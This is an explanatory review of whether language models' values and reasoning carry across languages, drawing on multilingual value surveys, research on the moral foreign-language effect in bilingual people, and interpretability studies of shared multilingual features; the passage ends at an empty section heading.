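# Do trained values and trained reasoning generalize differently across languages in language models?

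## What would it mean for a model's values or reasoning to depend on language?

People use large language models in many languages, but developers train them mostly on English. A model may therefore learn a method for solving equations, or a tendency to refuse to help with a crime, largely from English text. Researchers want to know whether the model still applies that method or shows that tendency when someone writes in Swahili or Czech.

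*Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) tested whether language models answer questions about values differently depending on the language. It used human translations from the European Values Study, an opinion survey, in eight languages, with five possible answers from strong agreement to strong disagreement. When Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was given the claim that work should have priority over spare time, its most common answer was agreement in two languages, the neutral option in three and disagreement in three. The same model disagreed in all eight languages with the claim that employers should prefer men to women.

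The answers alone cannot establish that the model has several sets of values about work or a single set about hiring. A difference between answers may come from how the question is worded. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to a political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French, then repeated the comparison with reworded questions. The overall pattern of differences between languages persisted, but the estimate for a particular model could change substantially.

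Conventions for saying yes and no also cause measurement problems. A person who disagrees may answer "Do you not agree?" with "yes" or "no", depending on the language and the construction. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) collected 1.1 million replies from eight models in six languages and compared each reply's opening word with the sentence that followed. The two conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative questions, so anyone who counts opening words will record changes of judgment that never happened.

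Labat and colleagues also varied the order and labelling of the options, which gave 5,760 versions of each question. Even Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the steadiest of the models, gave its commonest answer to only 59% of the versions on average. Language still mattered: after an adjustment for the number of variants, it predicted the answers better than the order of the options did. (People are not perfectly steady either, and accept sacrificing one person to save several somewhat more often when the dilemma is in a foreign language.)

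Matching answers across languages are also weak evidence of shared reasoning or values. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, gave six models reasoning problems in seven languages and kept only the pairs of replies that were both correct. They then compared the written steps on a scale from 0 (unrelated sentences) to 1 (translations of each other). The average scores were between 0.50 and 0.63. Two English replies to reworded versions of one problem resembled each other more than an English reply resembled its counterpart in another language. However, the written steps may not reflect the computation behind them. As for values, a model could have unconnected sets of them in eight languages and still condemn sexist hiring in all eight, because the text in each language condemns it.

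### How a model is built and trained

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which updates every list based on the tokens before it. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. The model uses the final layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An English word and its Arabic translation usually have no tokens in common, so any link between them must form during training.

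In pretraining, the model processes a huge amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to better predict the next token. The result is a base model. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) gives the example "I'm feeling overwhelmed with work. What should I do?" A base model continues this text, and it needs post-training to treat the words as a request for help.

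Post-training usually begins with fine-tuning on examples, in which the model learns to reproduce good replies to instructions. Preference training comes next and uses pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. Developers either train a second model, called a reward model, to score replies and then optimise for high scores, or they directly raise the probability of the preferred reply, a method called DPO (direct preference optimisation). For mathematics and similar subjects, many developers add reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model writes several solutions, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the successful solutions more probable. GRPO, a common version, uses differences in reward between solutions to the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem it always solves.

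Developers mostly teach values through examples and preferences, while much of their reasoning training rewards answers that can be checked. This difference complicates any comparison of values with reasoning. If reasoning carried over to other languages better than values did, the training method might be the cause.

English dominates every stage of training. Pretraining text comes largely from the web, where English is far more plentiful than any other language. The exact proportions are hard to give because developers often keep them private. When Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Issue*, related models' abilities to the amount of training text in each language, they had to estimate that amount from word counts in public web collections. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) points out that pretraining data cannot repeat all information in every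 language. Post-training data also skew toward English. For example, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, fine-tuned models on only the English part of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot.

### Right answers and steady answers

A value disposition is a model's stable tendency to favour some actions, outcomes or principles over others, including its tendency to refuse harmful requests. A reasoning skill is the ability to reach a correct answer through intermediate steps.

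Nobody can observe a disposition directly, so Bhatia and colleagues estimated it from 50 questions on each of 11 topics. They generated five replies to each question, had another model classify every reply as supporting, neutral or opposed, and averaged the results. The definition also requires a disposition to be stable. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) defines consistency as giving similar answers across paraphrases, related questions, multiple-choice and open formats, and translations. If rewording a question in English already changes a model's answers, a further change in Chinese is hard to interpret.

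Reasoning questions usually have a correct answer that stays the same in translation. For example, the sum of 36 and 59 is 95 in any language. But the right answer to some factual questions, such as the level of the minimum wage, depends on the language of the asker. *Location Not Found* (2026) collects questions of this kind, while *Evaluating the Elementary Multilingual Capabilities of Large Language Models with MultiQ* (2024) includes only questions whose answers do not vary with culture or time. Researchers who want to measure reasoning choose questions like those in MultiQ, which lets them report accuracy.

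Many value questions have no agreed answer, so what can be measured is whether a model answers them the same way in each language. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked models in four languages how they would vote on Swiss popular votes. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, while a model from the French company Mistral did so on 50.0%. These figures don't show which way a model ought to vote, since a model that answered "no" to everything would have scored 100%.

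High accuracy can also make reasoning look more consistent across languages than values do. If a model solves 90% of a set of problems in English and 90% of them in Thai, it must be right in both languages on at least 80% of them, however it works internally. Value questions have no answer key to guarantee this minimum agreement, so a raw comparison of consistency will tend to favour reasoning. Refusals are an intermediate case, since a developer can specify which requests a model should refuse and count the failures in each language.

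### One store, separate stores or uneven access

Researchers draw on three kinds of evidence: behaviour, representation and steering. Behaviour is what the model writes. Representation is what its hidden states contain, which researchers usually study with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect some property from the hidden states, such as whether a text is cruel. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Researchers test for use by steering, which means altering the hidden state while the model runs and observing the output. For example, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was completing a couplet and had selected "rabbit" as its rhyme. When the researchers subtracted the "rabbit" component from the hidden state, the line ended in "habit" instead.

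The remaining kind of evidence comes from training. Cross-lingual transfer occurs when a change produced by training in one language also appears in a language not used in that training. In *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) measure transfer by dividing the relative gain in the other language by the relative gain in the training language. If training in English raises English accuracy from 50% to 60%, a gain of one fifth, and Swahili accuracy from 20% to 22%, a gain of one tenth, the ratio is 0.5. If Swahili accuracy rose to 24% instead, the ratio would be 1, indicating full transfer, but the model would still fail 76% of the Swahili problems, so they also report absolute accuracy.

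Three hypotheses about how a model holds its values and skills lead to different expectations for each kind of evidence.

| Hypothesis | Behaviour | Hidden states | Training in one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared store | Answers match, apart from effects of wording | A probe or steering direction from one language works in the others | The change appears everywhere at about the same size |
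| A separate store for each language | Answers match only where the training text happened to agree | Probes and steering directions fail outside their own language | The change stays in that language |
| A shared store with uneven access | Answers are worse or less steady in some languages | The same direction exists everywhere but is weaker, or affects the output less | The change appears elsewhere at reduced size |

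Each hypothesis has some support. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used some of the same internal features when it gave the opposite of "small" in different languages, which supports the hypothesis of a shared store.

The best case for separate stores of knowledge in each language comes from Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*. They pretrained models from scratch on text containing invented facts, such as a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, and controlled how often each fact appeared in each language. They then estimated how much seeing a fact once in another language helped, relative to seeing it once in the test language. The figure was 0.9% for a small English–Arabic model. It was also effectively zero for a model trained on two copies of English that differed only in their token numbers. Differences in grammar or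 culture cannot explain that result, because the copies shared both. But the facts were new and arbitrary, the largest model had 7 billion parameters, and none of the models had been post-trained. Values may well behave differently, because they recur in many forms across the training text.

Cheng and colleagues favour uneven access as the explanation for some of their results. They had copies of the same small model play games against each other in different languages. One of the games, Nim, has a complete winning strategy. Two of the three models they tested mentioned it far less often in Arabic and Hebrew, and most of the remaining mentions came from games in which the model had switched to Latin script partway through its reasoning. Both models had therefore learned the strategy, but seemed less able to recall it when reasoning in Arabic or Hebrew.

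This does not quite rule out separate stores, because a model with an English store, a Hebrew store and some ability to translate would also play better after switching to English. The same ambiguity affects the finding in *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) that models could produce some facts in only one of two languages. A cleaner test controls what the model learned and in which language. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed every Persian mention of certain people and things from a stage of further pretraining, then asked about them in Persian. The model could produce some of the facts it had learned in English but not most of them, which fits uneven access better than either alternative.

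A model's values and reasoning may depend on language to different degrees. For example, a model could use the same method for arithmetic in every language but hold different views in different languages about children's duties to their parents.

In all the behavioural tests, the language of the question (the input language) may differ from the language in which the model writes out its steps (the reasoning language). In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), models given prompts in French, Chinese, Persian, Spanish or Arabic often reasoned in English. A test that changes only the input language may therefore leave the reasoning language unchanged.

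### Values from pretraining and values added later

A released model reflects every stage of its training. If it condemns sexist hiring in eight languages, it may have learned that view from pretraining text in each language, or developers may have added it through training in English and the view then spread to the others. Labat and colleagues suggest that training against harmful output could explain the agreement across languages, but their test cannot show whether it does. A probe on the finished model would not help either, because it would find the same hidden states regardless of which stage produced them.

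A model's values could plausibly originate in pretraining or in post-training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that directions separating kinds of moral language already exist in base models, and that post-training selectively changes them. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trace a bias in preference training to the base models used to build reward models. Bhatia and colleagues, who did not examine pretraining, found that fine-tuning on examples largely sets the stances a model expresses. Fine-tuning one Llama base model on the WildChat dataset raised its share of neutral replies about immigration by 38 percentage points. Fine-tuning the same base model on another instruction dataset, Alpaca, barely changed that share and made the model more supportive of immigration.

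Researchers have to measure a model before and after a known piece of training, or train matched copies that differ in one respect, to tell the origins apart. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels measured Olmo-3-7B, whose developers published every stage, before and after parts of its training. Safety-related values rose during fine-tuning and fell during preference training. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards changed the ranking of values very little, according to the longer account in *where do llm values come from*. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained matched copies on eleven sets of survey answers that differed only in the share reflecting one group's opinions. Neither experiment compared languages.

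Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) compared how values and reasoning carry across languages in *Helpfulness Hurts*. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with extra training on compassion for animals, and fine-tuned copies in English only, on either general assistance or computer code. On a compassion test with questions in other languages, the starting model scored 38.6%, the coding copy 48.6% and the assistance copy 22.9%. The models ranked in the same order in English, so the English fine-tuning had also shifted their compassion in other languages. On a test of moral reasoning, the coding copy led by 25.5 points in English, but the lead disappeared when the test combined questions in English, Malay and Hindi. Seawell and colleagues infer that values sit deeper in the model than reasoning does and transfer better across languages.

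That is the contrast at issue here, but the evidence for it is weak. The moral reasoning test has no answer key, so another model grades the replies. The coding copy also answered 60% of the Hindi questions in Hindi, compared with 23% for the assistance copy. Hindi replies from both copies scored lower, so the reply language may explain part of the coding copy's deficit in Hindi. The results are also hard to reconcile. In the mixed test, each language supplied a third of the questions, and the coding copy trailed by 5.3 points in Hindi, 0.8 in Malay and 1.1 overall. It must therefore have led by about 3 points in English, but it led by 25.5 in the English-only test.

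## Do people make different moral judgments in a second language?

Psychologists who study bilingual people face a similar difficulty. When a person's moral answer changes with the language, their values may have changed, but they may also have misunderstood the question or guessed. Most of the experiments use two dilemmas from philosophy. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, you can save the five only by pushing a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Both choices kill one person to save five, but people are far more willing to divert the trolley than to push the man.

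Psychologists call the decision to sacrifice one person to save five "utilitarian", because it produces the better total outcome, and the refusal "deontological", because it follows a rule against killing. These labels describe only the answer, since someone may agree to push the man because they care about the five or because they are indifferent to him.

### The original experiments

*Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) made the moral foreign-language effect widely known. In the first experiment, 317 people were randomly assigned to read the footbridge dilemma in either their native language or one they had learned later. In the second, 725 students considered both dilemmas in Spanish or English. The table gives the share who would push the man.

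| Native language | Foreign language | Participants | Would push (native) | Would push (foreign) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | English | 80 | 0% | 7.5% |
| English | Spanish | 112 | 28% | 44% |
| English | French | 107 | 20% | 33% |
| English or Spanish | Hebrew | 18 | 10% | 75% |
| Spanish | English (second experiment) | 397 | 19% | 47% |
| English | Spanish (second experiment) | 328 | 18% | 40% |

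The share rose in every group. The jump in Hebrew is based on only 18 people, and without them the overall share in the first experiment rose from 21% to 31%. In the second experiment, the overall share rose from 18% to 44%. The same students' answers to the switch dilemma barely changed, with 81% willing to divert the trolley in their native language and 80% in the foreign one.

These results count against the explanation that people who struggle with a foreign text answer at random. Random answers would push a figure of 18% up towards 50%, but they would also have pulled the 81% in the switch dilemma down towards 50%, which did not happen. Spanish-speaking culture cannot explain the effect either, because Spanish raised the share among native English speakers and English raised it among native Spanish speakers.

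Costa and colleagues attribute the effect to emotional distance. They adopt a theory in which a quick emotional reaction favours refusing to kill, while slower deliberation favours saving more lives. Earlier experiments had found that emotional phrases change the skin's electrical conductance less in a foreign language than in a native one. If the thought of pushing a man is less upsetting in a foreign language, people should rely on deliberation more often. Diverting a trolley is less upsetting than pushing a man, so the language should make little difference to that choice. However, 81% were already willing to divert the trolley, so the share also had little room to rise.

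The foreign language raised the share more among less proficient students, by 32 percentage points for those who rated their own skills below average and by 20 points for the rest. This may be because a language gains emotional force with practice, but it may also be because better readers misunderstand less. Some of the students took a three-question reasoning test as a check on understanding. Of those tested in the foreign language, 60% solved at least one problem, compared with 47% in the native language. Their moral answers therefore shifted without any loss on the reasoning test, although three questions are a crude measure.

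In the second experiment, everyone in a classroom used the same language, so differences between classes may have contributed to the gap. The statistical test did not account for this because it treated each student as independent.

### Weaker emotions or weaker rules

Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015) reproduced the effect in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* and then tested the emotional explanation. Among Italian students, 12.8% approved of pushing the man when they read the dilemma in Italian, and 40% when they read it in English or German. Language did not significantly affect the students' answers to a question about taking a train or a bus, which suggests they understood the texts.

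To test the role of emotion, Geipel and colleagues asked 152 Chinese students to rate on a seven-point scale how upset, worried and sad each dilemma had made them. Average distress was 5.38 in Chinese and 4.88 in English. It fell by about the same amount in both dilemmas, but the moral answers changed in only one. Approval of pushing the man rose from 9.7% in Chinese to 22.2% in English, while approval of diverting the trolley stayed at about 57%. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the effect of language on judgment passes through distress, gave a result indistinguishable from zero. The students also found the switch dilemma slightly more distressing than the footbridge dilemma, whereas the emotional explanation assumes that the footbridge dilemma is more distressing.

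These findings weaken the emotional explanation without refuting it. The students rated their distress after judging, so the judgment may have affected the rating. *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?* (Kirova, Tang and Conway, 2023) cites a later experiment in which people justified their decisions with more emotionally charged words in their native language, and emotion mediated the effect in highly emotional dilemmas. As evidence against the emotional explanation, *Decision-making depends on language* (Del Maschio, Crespi and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of people who spoke both Italian and Venetian, a regional language. The two languages produced similar emotional responses but different decisions on the footbridge dilemma.

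Geipel and colleagues propose that moral and social rules are harder to recall in a foreign language. Children learn most prohibitions in their native language, and people recall memories more easily in the language in which they formed them. A rule such as "don't push people" may therefore come to mind less easily in a language learned at school. No familiar rule forbids flipping switches, which would explain why using a foreign language doesn't change people's judgments in the switch dilemma.

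The researchers looked for the same pattern in a dilemma with no lives at stake. Someone short of money finds a wealthy person's wallet and considers keeping the cash. On a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory), native German speakers rated keeping it at 1.90 in German and 2.42 in English. Concern for the greater number cannot explain that rise, since only the finder benefits.

The same experiment included a parent who must smother a crying baby to stop soldiers from finding a hidden group. Ratings rose from 2.18 to 2.63, but not significantly. Geipel and colleagues suggest that this case differs because the baby would die anyway. However, the rise of 0.45 points is close to the 0.52 for the wallet, and the effect of language did not differ significantly between the dilemmas. With 72 participants, the experiment was too small to establish that language affects one dilemma and not the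 other. The wallet result therefore only modestly supports the explanation based on rules.

### Measuring concern about harm and concern about outcomes

If more people agree to push the man when the dilemma is in a foreign language, the usual scoring can't show whether they care less about harming him or more about saving the five. Process dissociation is a method for estimating the two concerns separately.

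Each dilemma has two versions. In one dilemma, a surgeon could end a coma patient's life support. In the first version, this would provide organs for five people who would otherwise die. In the second, it would only reduce the effects of a long-term disease in five people, which hardly justifies a death. Someone who cares only about outcomes accepts the harm in the first version but not the second, while someone who cares only about avoiding harm rejects it in both.

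The method assumes that a person judges by outcomes with probability U and, in the remaining cases, rejects harm with probability D. The person therefore rejects worthwhile harm with probability (1 − U) × D, and harm that is not worthwhile with probability U + (1 − U) × D. Subtracting the first rate from the second gives U, the outcome score. Dividing the first rate by 1 − U gives D, the harm score. The figures below are invented for illustration.

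| Case | Rejects harm that is not worthwhile | Rejects worthwhile harm | Outcome score (U) | Harm score (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native language | 80% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Foreign language, less concern about harm | 70% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Foreign language, less concern about both | 60% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.56 |

A conventional test uses only the dilemmas in which harm is worthwhile, so it would show no effect of language in the last row. The rejection rate there is 50% in both languages, even though both concerns have weakened.

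Kirova and colleagues gave ten pairs of dilemmas to 237 native Russian speakers, in Russian or English. On the conventional measure, participants accepted worthwhile harm in 42% of cases in Russian and 50% in English. Process dissociation measures reluctance to cause harm separately from concern with saving lives. The difference came from reluctance to cause harm, which was 0.35 standard deviations lower in English. Concern with saving lives differed by only 0.04 standard deviations, which was not significant.

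That result counts against the idea that a foreign language makes people deliberate more and therefore focus more on outcomes. According to Kirova and colleagues, earlier experiments with this method and related ones also found that people were less concerned about harm in a foreign language, and most found that they were less concerned about outcomes too. Kirova and colleagues take the lower harm score as support for the emotional explanation, but weaker access to rules would explain it equally well, because the score measures how consistently people reject harm, not why they reject it.

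The participants took a standardised English test, and Kirova and colleagues excluded the few with very low results. Among the rest, people with weaker English had lower outcome scores in English than in Russian, while people with stronger English had similar scores in both. Harm scores were lower in English regardless of proficiency. One explanation for the lower outcome scores is that reading in a foreign language leaves weaker readers with less attention for weighing good and bad consequences.

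Participants who reported understanding the English dilemmas better had higher scores for both harm and outcomes. Guessing could explain part of this pattern. Someone who answers at random rejects harm half the time in both versions, which gives an outcome score of 0 and a harm score of 0.5. Poor comprehension can therefore look like weaker moral concern, but it is unlikely to explain the whole result, since participants rated their understanding at 9 out of 10 on average.

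### How large is the effect?

When researchers pool many experiments, the effect is much smaller than in the original ones. *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022) confirmed an effect in personal dilemmas, in which someone harms the victim through direct contact. According to *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024), this analysis found no significant effect in impersonal dilemmas, such as the switch dilemma, and even the effect in personal dilemmas was below the conventional threshold for a "small" effect.

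Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, combined 97 results from 9,672 participants and found the same division but a larger effect. A foreign language raised utilitarian answers by 0.32 standard deviations in personal dilemmas. In impersonal dilemmas the increase was 0.11, below the usual 0.2 threshold for a small effect, and they conclude that there is no effect in these dilemmas. Geipel and colleagues had found an increase of 0.52 for the footbridge dilemma across their three experiments.

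Del Maschio and colleagues pooled 91 experiments, about a fifth of which concerned risky choices instead of moral dilemmas. They report an odds ratio of 1.34 in favour of utilitarian or unbiased choices in a foreign language. If 20% of people would push the man in their native language, this means that about 25% would in a foreign one. The second experiment of Costa and colleagues corresponds to an odds ratio of about 3.6. Results varied widely, and Del Maschio and colleagues expect 95% of similar future experiments to have odds ratios between 0.29 and 6.11, where a ratio below 1 means that the foreign language made people less utilitarian.

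Unlike the other two analyses, theirs found no significant difference between personal and impersonal dilemmas. Their published table also appears to reverse the answers from Costa and colleagues' experiments. For example, it lists 32 of 180 people as refusing to push the man in their native language, but those 32 are the 18% who agreed to push him. If the calculation also used reversed answers, the pooled figure understates the effect.

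The evidence on proficiency conflicts as well. Stankovic and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as better readers of the foreign language were less likely to make the utilitarian choice. Del Maschio and colleagues did not find that proficiency changed the effect. Nor did Circi, Gatti and colleagues (2021) in *The foreign language effect on decision-making*, though they found that the similarity between the two languages changed it. In *Foreign to whom?*, a study of 196 Italian–English bilinguals, language experience influenced moral decisions in some dilemmas but not others. Inaccurate self-ratings may partly explain the conflict. In the Russian sample, the correlation between self-rated and tested English proficiency was only 0.44.

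Gawronski and Ng also object that in the standard dilemmas, the utilitarian choice nearly always requires action and the deontological one requires doing nothing. Someone who refuses to push the man may simply dislike intervening, rather than be following a moral rule. One way to tell the difference is to use a dilemma in which the man is already falling into the trolley's path and you could save him by grabbing his arm. The rule about helping people then requires action, while saving the five requires doing nothing.

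The CNI model uses dilemmas of both kinds to estimate people's sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and general preference for inaction (I). Gawronski and Ng combined five experiments that used the model with speakers of Polish, German, English and Persian. Using a foreign language had no significant effect on any of the three measures. Its correlation was −0.059 with sensitivity to consequences, −0.046 with sensitivity to norms and 0.017 with preference for inaction. They conclude that the effect is probably small and unreliable, and that larger opposing effects are not canceling each other out.

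This conflicts with the lower harm score in the Russian sample. The dilemmas may explain part of the conflict. Those for the CNI model come from real events. In one, a hospital director must decide whether to give a patient a drug that will stop a virus from spreading but kill her, which involves nothing like the push in the footbridge dilemma. Most of the evidence fits a small effect, found mainly in dilemmas like the footbridge.

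### What the explanations would predict for a model

One could apply these explanations to a language model by treating the language with the most training text, usually English, as its native language and a language with little training text, such as Swahili, as a foreign one. Each explanation would then predict different moral answers from the model.

If emotional distance were the cause, the model would endorse pushing the man more often in Swahili, but it would not endorse diverting the trolley more often. Researchers can't measure a model's skin response, and any distress it reports is only text. But they could look for a direction in its hidden states that tracks emotional content and check whether activity along it is weaker in Swahili. If strengthening that activity by steering removed the difference between the languages, that would support the emotional explanation.

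If the model had weaker access to rules in Swahili, it would also be more lenient in that language about keeping the wallet and about other violations that save nobody. Stating the relevant rule in the prompt should reduce the difference between languages. This explanation closely resembles the hypothesis of a shared store with uneven access, because the model would have learned the rule but apply it less reliably in some languages.

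If the model deliberated more in Swahili, its outcome score would instead rise, and its written reasoning might be longer. The experiments on people count against this explanation. If the model understood Swahili poorly, its answers would move towards chance, which would lower the outcome score and usually the harm score too. It should then also fail more reasoning problems in Swahili, so researchers need to measure reasoning accuracy in the same languages before they interpret a moral difference as a difference in values.

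Process dissociation is easy to use on a model, since it requires only yes-or-no answers to pairs of dilemmas. But safety training could distort the scores, a problem that the experiments on people don't have. A model that had learned to reject every harmful act in English would have an outcome score of 0 and a harm score of 1. If it answered more flexibly in Swahili, that might be because its safety training had not carried over to Swahili.

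The analogy has deeper weaknesses. A model has no childhood in which parents scold it in one language, and it doesn't feel the emotions that words describe as it learns them. For a model, languages differ mainly in how much training text they have and what that text contains. Costa and colleagues could separate the effect of a foreign language from that of culture because Spanish was native to some of their students and foreign to others. To repeat that design, researchers would need to compare a model trained mostly on Spanish with one trained mostly on English. If they tested only a model trained mostly on English, and it was more willing to push the man when asked in Swahili, the cause could be either its weak grasp of Swahili or the views in its Swahili training text.

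One advantage of studying models is that a researcher can put the same dilemma to the same model in every language, as many times as necessary. The experiments that Del Maschio and colleagues pooled all compared different people in each language, so they cannot show that any one person holds two different views. Testing a model would still take many repetitions and rewordings, because the changes that Labat and colleagues produced just by reordering and relabelling the options could easily hide a shift from 20% to 25%.

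## Does a model have one shared space of meaning or one for each language?

A model could give matching answers across languages whether it has one shared store of meanings or a separate one for each language, so researchers examine its hidden states. Most of these studies use simple material such as opposites, capital cities and common nouns, which have clear equivalents in other languages.

### The opposite of "small"

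*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the same sentence in English, French and Chinese. Each version stopped just after an opening quotation mark, where the model had to supply the opposite of "small".

The researchers consider individual neurons hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. So they trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce most of Claude's internal computation with 30 million simpler units called features. Only a few features are active at once, and many respond to something recognisable, such as a word or a concept. The researchers traced which features strengthened which others and drew a diagram of the steps between the question and the answer. Because the diagram describes the second network and not Claude, they checked it by changing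 the same features in Claude.

The computation followed the same outline in all three languages. The early layers combined tokens into words, such as the several tokens that make up the French word "contraire" ("opposite"). Features for smallness and for oppositeness then became active. The oppositeness features changed which earlier tokens the model drew on, and this activated features that promote words for "large". Meanwhile, other features detected the language of the text, for instance by responding to an opening quotation mark in French. Near the end, both sets of features combined, and the language features determined which word for "large" the model produced.

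The features for smallness, oppositeness and largeness were mostly shared across languages, while those for quotation marks and for the final word were specific to a language. Of the 27 features in the shared parts of the diagram, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 affected the answer enough to remain in all three diagrams after the researchers removed the minor ones. The model used many of the same features in each language but did not rely on them equally.

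The researchers then swapped one group of features at a time.

| Features removed | Features added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oppositeness | Synonymy, taken from an English sentence | A synonym of "small" in the language of the question |
| Smallness | Heat, taken from an English sentence | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the question |
| The language of the text | Another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

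The first two swaps are the best evidence for a shared representation. Features found in English text had the right effect in French and Chinese, and the answers still came out in those languages. If the model had a separate store for each language, the English features should have done nothing or produced an English word. However, the researchers had to set the synonymy features to six times their normal strength. The swap began to work at about four times normal strength in every language, which suggests that the model responds to these features about equally in all three. Such unnatural settings show what the features can do, but the model may depend on them less in ordinary use.

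Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and this example is one of those. The method also cannot trace changes in which tokens the model draws on, and the step from "small" to "large" depends on such a change.

To find out how common sharing is, they recorded which features were active on paragraphs about many subjects and on translations of those paragraphs. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If a paragraph activated 60 features in English and 50 in French, with 30 in common, the overlap would be 30 out of 80, or 0.375. They made the same comparison for unrelated paragraphs, because some features respond to any text. Translations overlapped most in the middle layers and much less in the first and last layers.

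According to Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. The difference between the models was especially large for features shared between Chinese and the two European languages, which use a different script. This suggests that sharing grows with a model's size, but comparing only two models cannot separate the effect of size from that of other differences in their training.

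Overlap also increases with the length of the text. To test whether this happens only because longer texts give more features a chance to activate by accident, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, compared the first and last sentences of paired English and French paragraphs. The last sentences overlapped more than the first. In unrelated paragraphs they overlapped less, which accidental activations would not explain. In these preliminary results, the model appears to build up shared content as it reads. If so, the one-line questions in many surveys of models' values may draw on less shared content than a long conversation would.

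### Does sharing depend on English?

Claude's developers have not published the mixture of languages in its training text, so outsiders can't tell whether the shared features grew out of English. To investigate this, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They varied the share of English between 20% and 90% and divided the rest equally among the other four languages. They also trained a model on equal amounts of those four languages and no English. The main models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, very small by current standards.

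For each feature in a transcoder, they counted how many short passages in each language activated it, using equal numbers of passages per language. They turned the counts into shares and computed the entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₅ log p₅)

Here p₁ is the first language's share of the passages that activated the feature, p₂ is the second language's share, and so on. Dividing H by log 5, its highest possible value for five languages, gives a score between 0 and 1. The invented features below illustrate the scale.

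| Feature | English | French | German | Arabic | Chinese | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common in all five | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1.00 |
| Mostly English | 60% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.76 |
| English and French only | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.43 |
| Chinese only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.00 |

In the third row, for example, each of the two shares contributes 0.5 × log 2, or about 0.35. Dividing their total of 0.69 by log 5 (about 1.61) gives 0.43.

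The average score was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle layers and fell again towards the output. This happened at every proportion of English tested and in Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. The model that had never learned English showed the same curve, with its peak in layers 5 and 6, so a model doesn't need English to form a shared space in its middle layers.

A high score shows only that a feature is active in several languages, so a feature that responded to commas would score highly without carrying any meaning. Harrasse and colleagues therefore also traced individual predictions, such as the next day in a list of weekdays or the opposite of "men". These predictions passed through groups of multilingual features in the middle layers, which is closer to what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude.

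Harrasse and colleagues' results limit their claim that the shared middle is a fundamental property of the architecture. Their smallest models, which had four layers and were trained on simple children's stories, had similar scores in every layer. Increasing the proportion of English also raised the overlap between the features of other languages and those of English from 77% to 84%.

They also found a small set of features in the last layers that are active on at least half of the tokens in a particular language. Switching off one language's set and adding another's made the corresponding word in the new language much more likely. Getting exactly the right word usually took further adjustments.

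Even the models trained on equal amounts of each language did better in English. To find out why, the researchers gave a model extra training in Arabic, Chinese or German and looked for the features that changed most. They assumed that this training would strengthen whatever had been weak. The largest changes came in the late layers, where features that promote words in the target language became stronger. The researchers traced over 40 examples to illustrate how activating the changed features can help the model retrieve the right answer.

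Arabic also had a problem at the input. The software that splits text into tokens often broke Arabic words into small fragments, even though Harrasse and colleagues had trained it on equal amounts of text from all five languages. The first layers, up to layer 3, therefore had to use their capacity to reassemble words.

This diagnosis fits the hypothesis of a shared store with uneven access, since the model has multilingual features but has more trouble converting some languages into and out of them. The evidence about the late layers is weaker than the evidence about tokens. Those layers select the output words, so extra training in any language would probably change them even if they hadn't caused the earlier failures.

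### Models that learned only one language

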